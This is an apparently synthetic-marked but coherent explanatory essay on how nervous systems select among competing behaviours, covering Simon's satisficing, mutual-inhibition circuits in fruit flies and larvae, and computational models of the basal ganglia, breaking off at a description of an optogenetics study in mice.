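# How the brain selects among competing actions and strategies, and whether it finds the best option or a sufficient one

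## The selection problem and the meaning of best and good enough

Action selection is the process by which a nervous system determines which of several incompatible behaviours controls the body at a given moment. Biologists who study animal behaviour have long worked on it, often calling it decision-making, and engineers met the same problem when they built robots with several goals and one set of wheels. Researchers study which neurons settle the conflict, how they do so, and whether the animal ends up with the best available action or one that is merely sufficient.

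### Why animals have to select

A rat that is eating when a hawk appears overhead cannot use the same muscles to keep eating and run for cover at once. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, say that a selection problem arises whenever two or more systems require the same limited resource at the same time. Their simplified animal has three behaviours: feeding, drinking and escape. Each has a salience, a measure of urgency that combines external causes, such as the sight of food, with internal ones, such as low energy reserves. The behaviour with the highest salience should get full control of the muscles, since a half-strength mixture of eating and fleeing accomplishes neither. A competition that ends with one candidate active and the others silenced is called winner-take-all.

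That rule works poorly when two needs are nearly equal. A few mouthfuls bring the salience of feeding just below that of drinking, a few sips reverse the order, and the animal shuttles between food and water. Redgrave and colleagues call this dithering. They describe a remedy in which positive feedback adds support to whichever behaviour is already under way, so that a rival has to be clearly stronger to displace it.

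Redgrave and colleagues also extend the problem from muscles to thought. Suppose a person is sorting cards and knows two rules, one by colour and one by shape. A red triangle goes to the red pile under the first rule and to the triangle pile under the second, but the hand can go to only one. The person has to select a rule as well as a movement. If the next card belongs in the same pile under both rules, the movements no longer compete, but one rule is still in force, as a later card will reveal. Grooming, a reach and a sorting rule are all routines, meaning stored patterns of behaviour or thought that the nervous system can start as a unit. Redgrave and colleagues propose that one set of brain structures selects among both kinds. This is a hypothesis, and the similarity between the two problems is not enough to establish it.

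### The circuits in outline

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. An excitatory neuron makes its targets more likely to fire, and an inhibitory neuron makes them less likely to. Some neurons fire tonically, which means steadily and without any particular stimulus. Tonic inhibitory neurons keep their targets quiet by default, and a pause in their firing can be enough to make those targets fire, a process called disinhibition. Similarly, a car parked on a slope rolls when the handbrake is released, even if nobody presses the accelerator.

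The basal ganglia, a group of linked nuclei (clusters of neurons), lie beneath the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. According to a review by Coizet, Al Tannir and colleagues (2023), *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape*, the basal ganglia receive excitatory input from virtually the whole cortex, much of it arriving at the striatum. Their output nuclei, including the substantia nigra pars reticulata (SNr), fire continuously and inhibit both the thalamus, a structure near the middle of the brain that sends signals back to the cortex, and movement centres in the brainstem. These centres include the superior colliculus, a layered structure that contains a map of the visual field and helps to turn the eyes and head. In rats and mice, this map bears directly on the choice between feeding and fleeing. Its lateral part covers the lower visual field, where food is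 likely to be, and activity there produces orienting movements. The medial part covers the upper field, where predators tend to appear, and activity there produces escape.

In the model that Coizet and colleagues summarise, each candidate action has its own channel, a set of neurons that carries the signal favouring that action through the basal ganglia. The channel with the most support silences its part of the output nuclei, which disinhibits its target, while the targets of competing channels stay inhibited or become more inhibited. The model assumes this internal wiring, and testing it requires several kinds of experiment.

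### What each method can establish

Recording neurons with electrodes or imaging shows which ones are active when an animal sees, chooses or moves. Lesioning a brain region or temporarily inactivating it tests whether a behaviour needs that region. In optogenetics, researchers genetically modify chosen neurons to respond to light, then use light to excite or silence them. Exciting them tests whether their activity is sufficient to produce or bias a behaviour. The review *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* distinguishes necessity from sufficiency in this way. Wiring maps show which neurons could influence which others, but not what those connections do while the animal behaves.

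A neuron whose firing predicts an animal's choice need not cause that choice. Two neurons' activity can be correlated because a third drives both, as *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* points out, and a neuron may also receive signals about a decision that other neurons have already made. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* describes an example in which monkeys judged the direction in which they were moving while experimenters recorded from 129 neurons in cortical area MSTd and 88 in area VIP. The VIP neurons' activity was substantially more correlated with the monkeys' choices. Yet inactivating VIP did not significantly change how finely the monkeys could discriminate direction, while inactivating MSTd caused a large deficit.

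Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, found a similar result on a larger scale in mice trained to compare visual contrasts and report the answer by turning a wheel. Movement-related activity spread across the whole upper surface of the cortex, but silencing the cortex with light biased choices only when the light targeted visual areas or the secondary motor area.

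Interventions can also mislead. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that suppressing a motion-sensitive visual area shifted monkeys' choices only briefly. Averaging over a long run of trials could hide such an effect and lead an experimenter to conclude, wrongly, that the area plays no part in the choice.

### Best by what measure, and among which policies

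None of these methods can show by itself that an animal chooses well, because that judgment requires a standard. A policy is a rule that specifies what an animal does in each situation it may meet. A policy is optimal if it scores highest on a stated objective among a stated set of possible policies, so the term is meaningless unless both the objective and the set are specified.

Which policy is best depends on the objective. Suppose an animal earns one drop of juice for each correct judgement and nothing for an error. A hasty policy takes half a second per judgement and is right 75 per cent of the time; a careful policy takes two seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time. The careful policy is better by accuracy or by reward per trial. The ranking can change if the objective is reward rate, the average reward per unit of time with waiting time included. If one second passes between a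 judgement and the next trial, the hasty policy earns 0.75 drops every 1.5 seconds, or 0.50 drops per second, while the careful one earns 0.95 drops every 3 seconds, or about 0.32 per second. If the wait is ten seconds, the careful policy is better again, at 0.079 drops per second against 0.071. Ranking the policies by biological fitness, roughly an animal's contribution of offspring to later generations, might give a different result, since an animal that stares at one spot for two seconds may fail to notice a predator.

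The set of permitted policies matters just as much. Suppose food strictly alternates between a left and a right feeder. An animal that remembers its last visit can collect every item. An animal with no such memory and no other cue collects half of them on average, whatever mixture of left and right it adopts. All its policies are therefore optimal among those available to it, even though they collect only half as much as the other animal can.

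Neuroscientists do not always supply these details. *Striatal Neuropeptides Enhance Selection and Rejection of Sequential Actions* opens by moving from the need to share out the body's limited resources to the need for a mechanism that decides on "the optimal action in every situation", without specifying what quantity that action should maximise. The body clearly has to share out its resources, but this does not imply that it needs a mechanism that always selects the optimal action, which is a much stronger claim.

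### Simon's alternative

The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of a sufficient choice to decision theory. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he set out to replace the all-knowing chooser of economic theory with an organism that has limited information and computing power. In standard theory, the chooser had to assign a pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all the pay-offs on one scale and, in the theory's most common form, know the probability of each outcome. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could do, these computations when a choice is at all complex.

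Simon first simplified the pay-offs by counting every outcome as either satisfactory (1) or unsatisfactory (0). The chooser looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then for an action whose possible outcomes all fall within that set. When options come up one after another, the chooser takes the first that passes. A person selling a house might settle on $15,000 as the acceptable price and sell to the first buyer who offers more. Simon tried a procedure of this general kind on two chess positions. Sixteen further moves, eight by each side, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations, but he found he could get by examining fewer than 100.

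The aspiration level separates satisfactory options from unsatisfactory ones. In Simon's account, it rises when the chooser finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find, which makes the search likely to end. He allowed a separate level for each kind of pay-off, so a person comparing jobs could demand a certain salary and a certain climate without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. The competition among saliences, by contrast, requires a common currency for comparing hunger with fear, as Redgrave and colleagues note.

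Simon anticipated the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 may both be satisfactory, yet any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. He answered in part that the seller may never face both offers at once, and that a two-valued scale, satisfactory or unsatisfactory, may approximate the seller's real preferences well enough if extra money beyond some point adds little. No option ranks above a satisfactory one on that scale. A satisfactory choice can fall short of the best only on a finer scale, so the gap between "good enough" and "best" depends on the objective, as does the meaning of "optimal".

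Simon's 1956 sequel, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", turned from the organism to its surroundings. He describes it in his autobiography, *Models of my life*, as a formal model, built around the metaphor of a maze, of how an organism could meet many needs at a satisfactory level and survive. He argued that simple choice mechanisms can be adequate because environments have regularities that make elaborate ones unnecessary. He used the verb "satisfice" in the paper and concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimise, though he admitted that the data behind this conclusion were scanty.

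To satisfice is to stop at an option or policy that is good enough, without seeking the best one. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, identify two parts in Simon's idea, an aspiration level and a search. They argue that satisficing typically does worse than optimisation when the chooser knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, but can do better than far more complicated strategies when nobody can foresee the outcomes or the problem is too large to compute.

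Psychologists also use "maximising", much more loosely, to describe a personality trait. Wang and Zhang (2021), in *High-Definition Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Over the Right Lateral Prefrontal Cortex*, passed a weak current through the scalps of 64 students. Average scores on a "maximization" questionnaire, which asks people how they tend to choose, rose from 57.79 under sham stimulation to 59.08. The experiment did not measure whether the students' choices came any closer to a maximum.

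### Counting the cost of computation

A resource-rational policy is one that is optimal once the costs and limits of computation count as part of the problem. An animal that gives up some accuracy to save time and energy may be suboptimal on accuracy and optimal on this wider score. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, offer an unusually explicit version. They trained artificial networks to classify images while minimising a single sum:

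total cost = task error + λ<sub>b</sub> × breadth + λ<sub>d</sub> × depth + λ<sub>t</sub> × time

Breadth and depth here are penalties on the size of the network, time is the number of processing steps, and each λ is a weight that sets how heavily a term is penalized. Training produced shallow, wide networks when depth was heavily penalized, and narrow, deep ones of comparable accuracy when breadth was. Which design counts as better therefore depends on the weights, and researchers studying a brain don't know these in advance.

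Butkus and colleagues trace this approach to Simon, whom they read as proposing that people optimise within cognitive limits. His 1955 paper is more cautious. Simon granted that there could be an optimal amount of searching if pay-offs and the resources used in searching were measurable on one scale, but his central argument was that the organism does not generally know what resources a search will require. An animal may be both satisficing and resource-rational, because the first term describes how it stops searching and the second describes how the result scores. Researchers debate how far such scoring explains real choices, and how easily the assumed penalties for using resources can be adjusted to fit any behaviour.

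### Strong bids, high rewards and well-tuned circuits

When people say that the brain selects the best action, they often mean one of three different things. The most modest claim is that a circuit picks the action with the strongest signal. Recordings and interventions can confirm this, but they don't show whether a signal's strength reflects how much the action would benefit the animal. If a rat's hunger signals are too strong relative to its fear signals, a winner-take-all circuit that works perfectly will keep it eating even as a hawk approaches.

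The claim that a policy maximises reward is about behaviour, and it requires an objective and a set of alternatives. It could be true of an animal with no internal competition, such as one with a single fixed reflex in an environment where that reflex always brings the most reward.

The claim that evolution or learning has tuned the circuit is a claim about its history. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that saliences should depend partly on inherited wiring and partly on experience, and that even a fairly weak sign of danger should interrupt a meal. A rat wired this way would have a poor reward rate in a laboratory cage without predators, because it would interrupt its meals for no benefit, though the same wiring may serve it well outdoors. Tuning can also make a circuit better than its predecessors but still leave it well short of the best one possible.

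### Two thresholds

Many models of choice contain a threshold, but a threshold is not always a sign of satisficing. An evidence threshold is the amount of accumulated evidence at which deliberation stops. A monkey judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right may add up noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two limits, as in the drift-diffusion model. Raising this threshold makes an animal slower and usually more accurate. An acceptance threshold is the value above which an animal takes an option instead of searching further, as when a bird eats large insects and passes over small ones. The animal becomes choosier as this threshold rises. The bird may well use both kinds of threshold, since it has to gather some evidence about an insect's size before it can tell whether the insect is large enough.

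An animal that uses either threshold is not necessarily satisficing. Stopping early can maximise reward rate, as the hasty policy did when trials followed one another quickly. Simon made this point about acceptance thresholds in an appendix to the 1955 paper. A seller who knows the probabilities of future offers can compute the acceptance price that maximises the expected sale price, while a seller without that knowledge sets a high price, watches the offers and adjusts. Both turn down offers below their price and accept one above it, so an observer could not tell from a single sale which kind of seller had made it.

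A threshold that moves in a sensible direction is only weak evidence that an animal is optimizing. An optimal acceptance price rises when better offers are on the way, but Simon's aspiration level also rises when satisfactory options are easy to find. To test for optimality, the experimenter has to state the objective and the permitted policies, calculate the optimal threshold, and measure how far the animal's threshold is from it. Even an exact match would not show how the animal set its threshold, because gradual adjustment from experience can produce the same threshold as calculation.

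## Mutual inhibition between behaviours in small nervous systems

The simplest circuit that can settle a conflict between two behaviours has two groups of neurons, each of which drives one behaviour and inhibits the other group. Much of the evidence for such circuits in real nervous systems comes from fruit flies and their larvae, because researchers can map their wiring down to single synapses (the junctions between neurons) and switch chosen neurons on or off.

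### A model with two units

Suppose unit A drives feeding and unit B drives drinking. Each receives an input, the strength of the bid for its behaviour, and settles at that input minus w times the other unit's activity. The number w is the strength of the inhibition, and activity can never fall below zero. With an input of 10 for feeding and 8 for drinking:

A = max(0, 10 − w × B)

B = max(0, 8 − w × A)

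If w is 0.5, A settles at 8 and B at 4. The inhibition has widened the gap between them, but both are still active, so the animal would try to eat and drink at once.

If w is 1.5, only one unit stays active. When A is active at 10, it subtracts 15 from B's input of 8 and silences it. When B is active at 8, it subtracts 12 from A, which exceeds A's input of 10, so A is silenced. Both outcomes are stable, so the result depends on what was happening before. If both units start from silence and respond equally fast, A wins. If the animal was already drinking when hunger rose to 10, it keeps drinking, even though feeding now has the stronger input. Feeding can displace drinking only if its input rises above 12.

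When the inhibition strength w is between 0.8 and 1.25, one unit silences the other and the stronger bid always wins, whatever the animal was doing. A circuit can therefore be winner-take-all without protecting the behaviour already under way. It starts to protect that behaviour when the inhibition is strong enough to outweigh the difference between the bids. This protection is a form of the positive feedback that Redgrave and colleagues proposed as a remedy for dithering, since a unit that silences its rival also stops the rival from inhibiting it.

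Performing a behaviour tends to reduce the input that drives it, as eating reduces hunger. With the inhibition strength w at 1.5 and thirst steady at 8, feeding continues until its input drops below about 5.3. Drinking then takes over and continues until its own input drops below about 3.6. With w at 1, the animal would switch as soon as one input fell below the other, so it would dither. Bouts last longer when inhibition is stronger or the competing input is weaker.

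### Three ways to wire the inhibition

The two-unit model uses reciprocal inhibition, in which each unit's activity suppresses the other's. In feed-forward inhibition, the input that excites one unit also excites an inhibitory neuron that suppresses the rival, so the suppression depends only on the inputs. With inputs of 10 to A and 8 to B, A's activity would be 10 − w × 8 and B's would be 8 − w × 10. These equal 6 and 3 when w is 0.5, but both are negative when w is 1.5, and neither behaviour starts. This wiring can act quickly because no feedback loop has to settle, but it has no memory and cannot favour the behaviour already under way.

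Feed-forward inhibition also has trouble separating closely matched options, according to a theoretical review by Mysore and Kothari (2020), *Mechanisms of competitive selection*. If two options produce noisy firing rates of 10 ± 0.8 and 8 ± 0.6 spikes per second, the gap on a single trial may be tiny, and amplifying both does not help because the noise grows too. Mysore and Kothari argue that a circuit needs feedback inhibition between the options to pick the stronger one whatever their values. To guarantee a single winner, they add recurrent excitation, in which active neurons excite one another. Feedback slows selection, and in the two-unit model the winner takes longer to pull ahead the closer the inputs are.

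Reciprocal inhibition can support alternation as well as persistence. Syed, Ravbar and Simpson (2026), in *Inhibitory circuits control leg movements during Drosophila grooming*, used electron microscope images to trace about 120 inhibitory neurons that control a fly's front leg. At one joint, some of these neurons inhibit the motor neurons that bend the leg and others inhibit those that straighten it. Members of the two groups also inhibit each other, through connections of roughly 5 to 50 synapses. Position sensors in the leg connect to both groups, so bending could promote straightening, and straightening could promote bending. When Syed and colleagues silenced a subset of the inhibitory neurons, the front legs locked in a bent position in all 22 headless flies they tested. The leg evidently needs these neurons to alternate. But silencing them removed their direct inhibition of the motor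 neurons as well as their inhibition of each other, so the experiment does not isolate the contribution of the reciprocal connections.

In disinhibition, which the basal ganglia use to release movements, neuron C inhibits neuron B, which normally inhibits neuron A. When C fires, A can become active at once if it is already receiving excitation, but without excitation it may stay inactive. If A also excites C, the resulting loop keeps A active after it has started.

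Vertebrates also have small selection circuits. In *A circuit motif in the zebrafish hindbrain*, Koyama, Minale and colleagues (2016) mapped a network, containing key inhibitory neurons, that helps determine whether an escaping fish turns left or right. They tested the network's parts by destroying neurons with a laser.

### The order in which a dusty fly cleans itself

A fruit fly coated in dust cleans its eyes first, then its antennae, abdomen, wings and thorax. Each movement may trigger the next. Alternatively, dust may excite all the cleaning movements at once, and they compete, with earlier movements suppressing later ones. *A suppression hierarchy among competing motor programs drives sequential grooming in Drosophila* (Seeds, Ravbar and colleagues, 2014) describes ways to tell these explanations apart.

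Researchers bred flies with a heat-sensitive channel in selected neurons, so that warming a fly to 30°C made those neurons fire. Depending on the neurons, the warmed fly cleaned its head, abdomen, wings or legs for up to 25 minutes, even without dust. They then covered warmed flies in dust, waited 25 minutes and measured what was left, using at least 26 samples of each body part. Flies driven to clean their heads left their hind parts dirty. Flies driven to clean their abdomens cleaned their heads first, as normal flies do, but then stayed on the abdomen and neglected the wings and thorax. Cleaning one part therefore suppressed the cleaning of parts later in the normal order, but not of earlier ones. This is unlikely to be an artefact of the heating, since dust on the head could override the artificial drive to clean the abdomen.

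When cooling switched off the artificial drive, clean flies did not start the next movement, as they should have if each movement triggered the one after it. Dusty flies resumed grooming at the next dirty part in the order, so those with clean heads and abdomens groomed their wings.

Seeds and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a simulation in which the most active cleaning movement wins and removes some dust, which lowers that movement's activity. The simulation produced the correct order equally well whether the head was more sensitive to dust than the wings or earlier movements inhibited later ones but not the reverse, so the behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is true. In the first version, the order comes entirely from differences in sensitivity to dust, and equal inhibition between all the movements would produce it. The simulation also picked each winner by taking the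 largest number, so its success is not evidence that neurons make the selection by inhibiting one another. Silencing the neurons that triggered cleaning did not stop dusty flies from grooming, so those neurons are sufficient for the movements but have not been shown to be necessary. A later wiring study, *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, still describes the full circuit behind such sequences as unfinished work.

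### Startle against escape in the larva

Researchers can study the competing neurons more closely in fly larvae. A puff of air usually makes a larva hunch (pull in its head) or bend and hold still. A painful stimulus makes it curl into a C shape and roll away. In *Neural circuits underlying context-dependent competition between defensive actions in Drosophila larvae*, Lehman, Barré and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a larva is driven toward both kinds of response at once.

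The researchers started from a genetic line found in an earlier screen of about 290,000 larvae, *Identifying neural substrates of competitive interactions and sequence transitions during mechanosensory responses* (2020). Activating the line's labelled neurons with light made larvae curl and roll without any painful stimulus. Adding a strong air puff cut the share of larvae that curled from 67 to 45 per cent, and the share of curls that led to a roll from 70 to 30 per cent.

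Lehman and colleagues then combined three intensities of light with two strengths of puff. The strong puff reduced rolling at every light level, but the medium puff did so only when the light was low or medium. Light also suppressed hunching. Hunching became rarer when the light and puff came together, and no larva hunched when the light came on three seconds before the puff. This resembles the advantage of the unit that is already active in the two-unit model, but the experiment doesn't isolate that advantage, because the light stayed on and the escape neurons may have been more active by the time the puff arrived.

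The genetic line labels two types of neuron, and the wiring map suggested that they do different jobs. A19c neurons receive signals from neurons that carry information about painful stimuli, and TDN neurons receive signals directly from the sensors that detect air puffs and vibration. To separate their effects, the researchers activated random subsets of the labelled neurons in 25 larvae. Five hunched, four rolled and four curled. The larvae that hunched had active TDN neurons and few or no active A19c neurons, while those that rolled had active A19c neurons and no active TDN neurons. Calcium imaging, in which neurons glow more brightly when active, showed that vibration strengthened TDN's response and weakened A19c's. More vibration weakened A19c's response further, and stronger activation of A19c partly overcame this effect.

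Lehman and colleagues conclude that startle and escape inhibit each other without a fixed hierarchy. Their behavioural evidence for this is good, and they also show where the inhibition acts in one direction. They did not identify the neurons that inhibit A19c during vibration.

*Feeding state-dependent neuropeptidergic modulation of reciprocally interconnected inhibitory neurons biases sensorimotor decisions* (De Tredern, Manceau and colleagues, 2025) examined the choice between hunching and head casting, a side-to-side exploratory movement of the head. One inhibitory neuron, Griddle-2, promotes hunching, and another, Handle-b, works against it. Silencing Handle-b made Griddle-2 respond more strongly to vibration. In normally fed larvae, silencing Griddle-2 likewise strengthened Handle-b's response. Each neuron therefore inhibits the other, as expected from the wiring map.

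Diet shifts the balance between hunching and head casting. After 90 minutes on only sugar, larvae hunched less and cast their heads more. Their vibration sensors responded as before, but Griddle-2 responded less and Handle-b more. Hunger for protein, or perhaps thirst, had changed activity within the circuit without changing the larvae's sensitivity to the threat.

This circuit also contains a disinhibition loop. Basin-2, a neuron needed for head casting, excites Handle-b, which inhibits the neurons that inhibit Basin-2. Once active, Basin-2 therefore helps to keep itself active. When de Tredern and colleagues silenced Handle-b in normally fed larvae, Basin-2 almost stopped responding. The circuit is not fully understood. Silencing Griddle-2 should have freed Basin-2 from inhibition, but in sugar-fed larvae it made Basin-2 respond less.

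### Song against vibration in courtship

A courting male fly sings by fluttering one wing and sends vibrations through the ground by quivering his abdomen. Steinfath, Khalili and colleagues (2025), in *A neural circuit for context-dependent multimodal signaling in Drosophila*, recorded 11 courting pairs on a floor fitted with microphones. The males vibrated for about 24 per cent of the time and sang for about 14 per cent, but the two overlapped in only about 1 per cent of cases. Physical constraints do not explain this separation, since 19 per cent of vibrations occurred while a wing was extended.

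The signal a male produces depends partly on whether he and the female are moving. Males mostly vibrated when both flies were still. Vibrations rose by 30 per cent when the researchers used light to stop the female, and nearly vanished when they made her walk.

Steinfath and colleagues tested for inhibition by activating two types of brain neuron in males that were already courting. Activating P1a neurons, which promote vibration, interrupted song in every fly, including those that did not start to vibrate. Activating pC2l neurons, which promote song, stopped vibration in almost every fly, including those that did not start to sing. The flies that stopped one signal without starting the other provide the strongest evidence for inhibition here, because if the first signal stopped only when the other replaced it, it should have continued in these flies. However, activating P1a neurons also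 brings the male to a halt, and males tend to sing when one of the flies is moving, so the halt itself might account for some of the lost song.

Nobody has yet found the inhibitory connections. Steinfath and colleagues place them downstream of P1a and pC2l, either among the neurons that descend from the brain or in the movement centres of the nerve cord. Their computer model, which includes a still hypothetical descending neuron for vibration, reproduced the measured behaviour well. Without mutual inhibition, the two signals overlapped too much in the model.

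Courtship persists through slower processes than the mutual inhibition that keeps the signals apart. In males on their own, briefly activating P1a led to vibrations that outlasted the activation by tens of seconds. In the model, this persistence comes from slowly fading activity in P1a and from a network of neurons that keep exciting one another. The after-effects were weaker and shorter in males that had a live female to court, so her presence partly overrides these processes.

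### Alternating needs

In the preprint *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding, and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility*, Ladd and Simpson (2025) tested whether a fly ranks all its needs and satisfies them from the top down, as the grooming sequence might suggest. They covered a male in dust, starved him for up to 24 hours, put him with a virgin female, or combined two or three of these conditions, then scored his behaviour for the first five minutes.

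Dusty, hungry males went back and forth between cleaning and eating, rather than finishing cleaning first as a strict ranking predicts. Each behaviour took up less time than it did alone, and bouts were generally shorter when behaviours competed. The table gives average bout lengths in seconds from Ladd and Simpson.

| Behaviour | No competition | Against grooming | Against feeding | Against courting | All three together |
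|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming | 12.45 | – | 7.27 | 9.05 | 9.54 |
| Feeding | 13.56 | 6.30 | – | 10.36 | 3.55 |
| Courting | 4.82 | 1.19 | 1.74 | – | 0.59 |

The preprint lists food as the competing option for the 6.30-second feeding bouts, presumably a mistake for dust. With all three options present, courting bouts shrank to about an eighth of their usual length, while the change in grooming was not statistically significant. Ladd and Simpson call this a soft hierarchy, with grooming ahead of feeding and feeding ahead of courting. Males also started the three behaviours in that order, but this may be partly because dust stimulates a fly immediately, whereas the fly has to find food and females.

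Alternation is compatible with the kind of competition Seeds and colleagues described. Their flies often returned to parts they had already cleaned, and so did their simulated flies, because the drives to clean different parts become more equal as the dust comes off. Any circuit in which a behaviour weakens its own drive will tend to alternate, and the two-unit model also predicts shorter bouts when the competing behaviour has a stronger drive. The data fit that model, but separate circuits for each pair of behaviours could produce the same pattern. Ladd and Simpson favour separate circuits because none of the genes and neurons they tested affected all the choices. That evidence is weak so far, because they tested only a handful of candidates and their main comparison of grooming with feeding used 10 flies per condition.

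### The missing payoffs

These experiments show how flies resolve conflicts but provide little evidence about whether they resolve them well. Seeds and colleagues suggest that the grooming order reflects the value of each body part: clear eyes matter most, the antennae house several senses, and the abdomen carries openings for breathing. They reason in the same way about molluscs that suppress mating to feed, inferring that food must be rarer than mates. These explanations are plausible, but Seeds and colleagues infer the values from the behaviour, and one could explain almost any order that way, for example by citing the importance of flight if flies cleaned their wings first.

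A proper test would measure the payoffs separately. Researchers can already keep a fly cleaning one part at the expense of others, so they could alter its priorities and compare how well it then detects predators, survives or reproduces. None of these studies made that comparison. Steinfath and colleagues come closest, arguing that standing still helps vibrations pass through the legs of both flies. This is a good reason to think the male's timing is useful, but they did not test whether males with better timing mate more successfully.

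The same gap makes it hard to judge a circuit that favours the current behaviour. Staying with an adequate behaviour when a better one is available looks like satisficing, but it can be optimal when switching takes time. Suppose the current behaviour yields 8 units of benefit per second and the alternative yields 10, but switching wastes 3 seconds. If both opportunities will last 10 seconds, staying earns 80 units and switching earns 70. If they will last a minute, staying earns 480 and switching earns 570. The break-even point is 15 seconds, so the same circuit is optimal for shorter opportunities and wasteful for longer ones. The chambers that Ladd and Simpson used were 15.6 millimetres across, and food, dust and a female were never more than a few steps apart, so frequent switching wastes little time there. Outdoors, where a meal and a mate may be far apart, the same bout lengths could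 be a poor policy, or the flies might not alternate so quickly.

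## The basal ganglia and their two pathways

Most of the fly circuits resolve conflicts locally, through inhibition between competing groups of neurons. The number of connections this requires grows quickly with the number of behaviours. If each behaviour has to inhibit all the others, five behaviours need 20 inhibitory connections and fifty need 2,450, and adding one more to the fifty takes another 100. A shared selector needs fewer connections, because each behaviour requires only one to send its bid to the selector and one to receive a signal back. Fifty behaviours then need 100 connections, and adding another takes two more.

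### A central selector

Redgrave and colleagues compared several ways of organising selection and found that a central switching mechanism has significant advantages. They propose that the basal ganglia of vertebrates evolved to serve as this mechanism. The American neurologist Jonathan Mink had made a similar argument earlier, in 1996, that the basal ganglia release a wanted movement while holding back its competitors.

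A central selector saves connections only if it can compare bids without pairwise inhibition of its own. Otherwise the 2,450 connections move inside it, although they would be shorter there. A central selector is also a single point of failure, and it lengthens the path from stimulus to response. A fish that has to bend away from a predator within milliseconds may do better with a small dedicated circuit, such as the one Koyama and colleagues mapped in the zebrafish hindbrain.

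The basal ganglia are very old. Sten Grillner and his colleagues found that lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors separated from those of mammals more than 500 million years ago, have the same main nuclei and the same two pathways as mammals. An arrangement that has lasted this long probably does something useful for many kinds of animal. Its age is not evidence that its function is selection, or that it performs its function as well as possible. Evolution can also preserve a circuit because too many other structures have come to depend on it.

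### The Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave model

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (2001), in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I*, turned the proposal into a working model. They represent each action's salience as a single number, so choosing an action means choosing the strongest signal. Each unit stands for a population of neurons and is a "leaky integrator" (Prescott et al., *A Robot Model of the Basal Ganglia*), meaning its activity builds up while input arrives and drains away when the input stops.

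The cortex sends every bid to both the striatum and the subthalamic nucleus, a small group of excitatory neurons below the thalamus. The striatum sends focused inhibition to the output nuclei, including the SNr, so a bid for feeding inhibits only the feeding channel. The subthalamic nucleus excites the output nuclei diffusely, so the same bid also excites every channel. Output falls in the winning channel, where the focused inhibition outweighs the diffuse excitation, and this fall releases the action. Output rises in the losing channels, where the excitation is greater.

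A simplified version with three channels makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose that every output channel has a resting activity of 10, that the diffuse excitation equals the sum of all the bids, and that the focused inhibition equals 2.5 times a channel's own bid:

output = max(0, 10 + sum of all bids − 2.5 × own bid)

| Channel | Bid | Diffuse excitation | Focused inhibition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
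| Feeding | 10 | 15 | 25 | 0 |
| Drinking | 4 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Escape | 1 | 15 | 2.5 | 22.5 |

Output in the feeding channel drops from 10 to 0 and the animal eats, while output in the other two channels rises above its resting level. If a hawk appears and the bid for escape jumps to 30, output in the escape channel falls to 0 and output in the feeding channel rises to 29. *The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device* (Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave, 1998) had already described how the circuit could switch cleanly between competitors in this way. The circuit doesn't need separate inhibitory connections between every pair of channels, because the subthalamic nucleus pools the bids and sends the total to every channel. The number of connections therefore grows in proportion to the number of behaviours.

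When two bids are closely matched, the model can fail to select either behaviour. If drinking's bid rises from 4 to 8 in the original example, feeding's output is 4 and drinking's is 9. Feeding still starts if its movement centre needs output to fall below 5. But if both bids are 10, both outputs are 6 and neither behaviour starts. The model has this weakness because its selection pathway is feed-forward, which also prevents it from favouring the behaviour already under way. The basal ganglia do send signals back to the cortex through the thalamus, and this longer loop could help a behaviour persist by strengthening the selected behaviour's bid.

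Many weak bids would also overwhelm the simplified circuit. If feeding bids 10 and five other behaviours bid 4 each, the diffuse excitation is 30 and feeding's output is 15, which is higher than at rest, so the strongest bid fails. Halving the excitation solves the problem, because feeding's output returns to 0 while each rival's is 15. Gurney and colleagues assign this regulation to a second set of connections, which they call the control pathway. It runs through the external part of the globus pallidus (GPe), a nucleus that inhibits the subthalamic nucleus and receives excitation from it. When many bids make the subthalamic nucleus more active, the GPe also becomes more active and inhibits the subthalamic nucleus more strongly.

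A similar circuit can compute a statistically optimal choice under certain assumptions, but the circuit described here simply favours the strongest bid.

### The wiring of the direct and indirect pathways

The model departs from the usual division of the basal ganglia into a direct and an indirect pathway, which dates from around 1990. Both pathways begin with neurons that are intermingled in the striatum. Direct-pathway neurons inhibit the output nuclei. Indirect-pathway neurons inhibit the GPe, which normally inhibits the output nuclei, so their activity allows output to rise. Direct-pathway neurons carry mostly D1 receptors for dopamine, a chemical signal, while indirect-pathway neurons carry mostly D2 receptors. Geneticists can use this difference to make only one kind of neuron respond to light.

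The indirect pathway has two branches. According to *Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic*, a review by Dunovan and Verstynen (2016), the short branch runs directly from the GPe to the output nuclei and stays within one channel. The long branch passes through the subthalamic nucleus and spreads across channels. An indirect-pathway neuron that is active during feeding could therefore suppress feeding through the short branch, or both feeding and competing actions through the long branch. Anatomists have not traced these connections neuron by neuron, so the known wiring is compatible with very different accounts of what the pathway does.

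### Opposing pathways

In the oldest account, called Go/No-go, the direct pathway promotes movement and the indirect pathway suppresses it. Kravitz, Freeze and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Regulation of parkinsonian motor behaviors by optogenetic control of basal ganglia circuitry*. In mice, they made the neurons of one pathway or the other sensitive to light in the dorsomedial striatum, the upper part of the striatum nearest the brain's midline. The mice had no task and moved freely while the light came on for about 30 seconds at a time.

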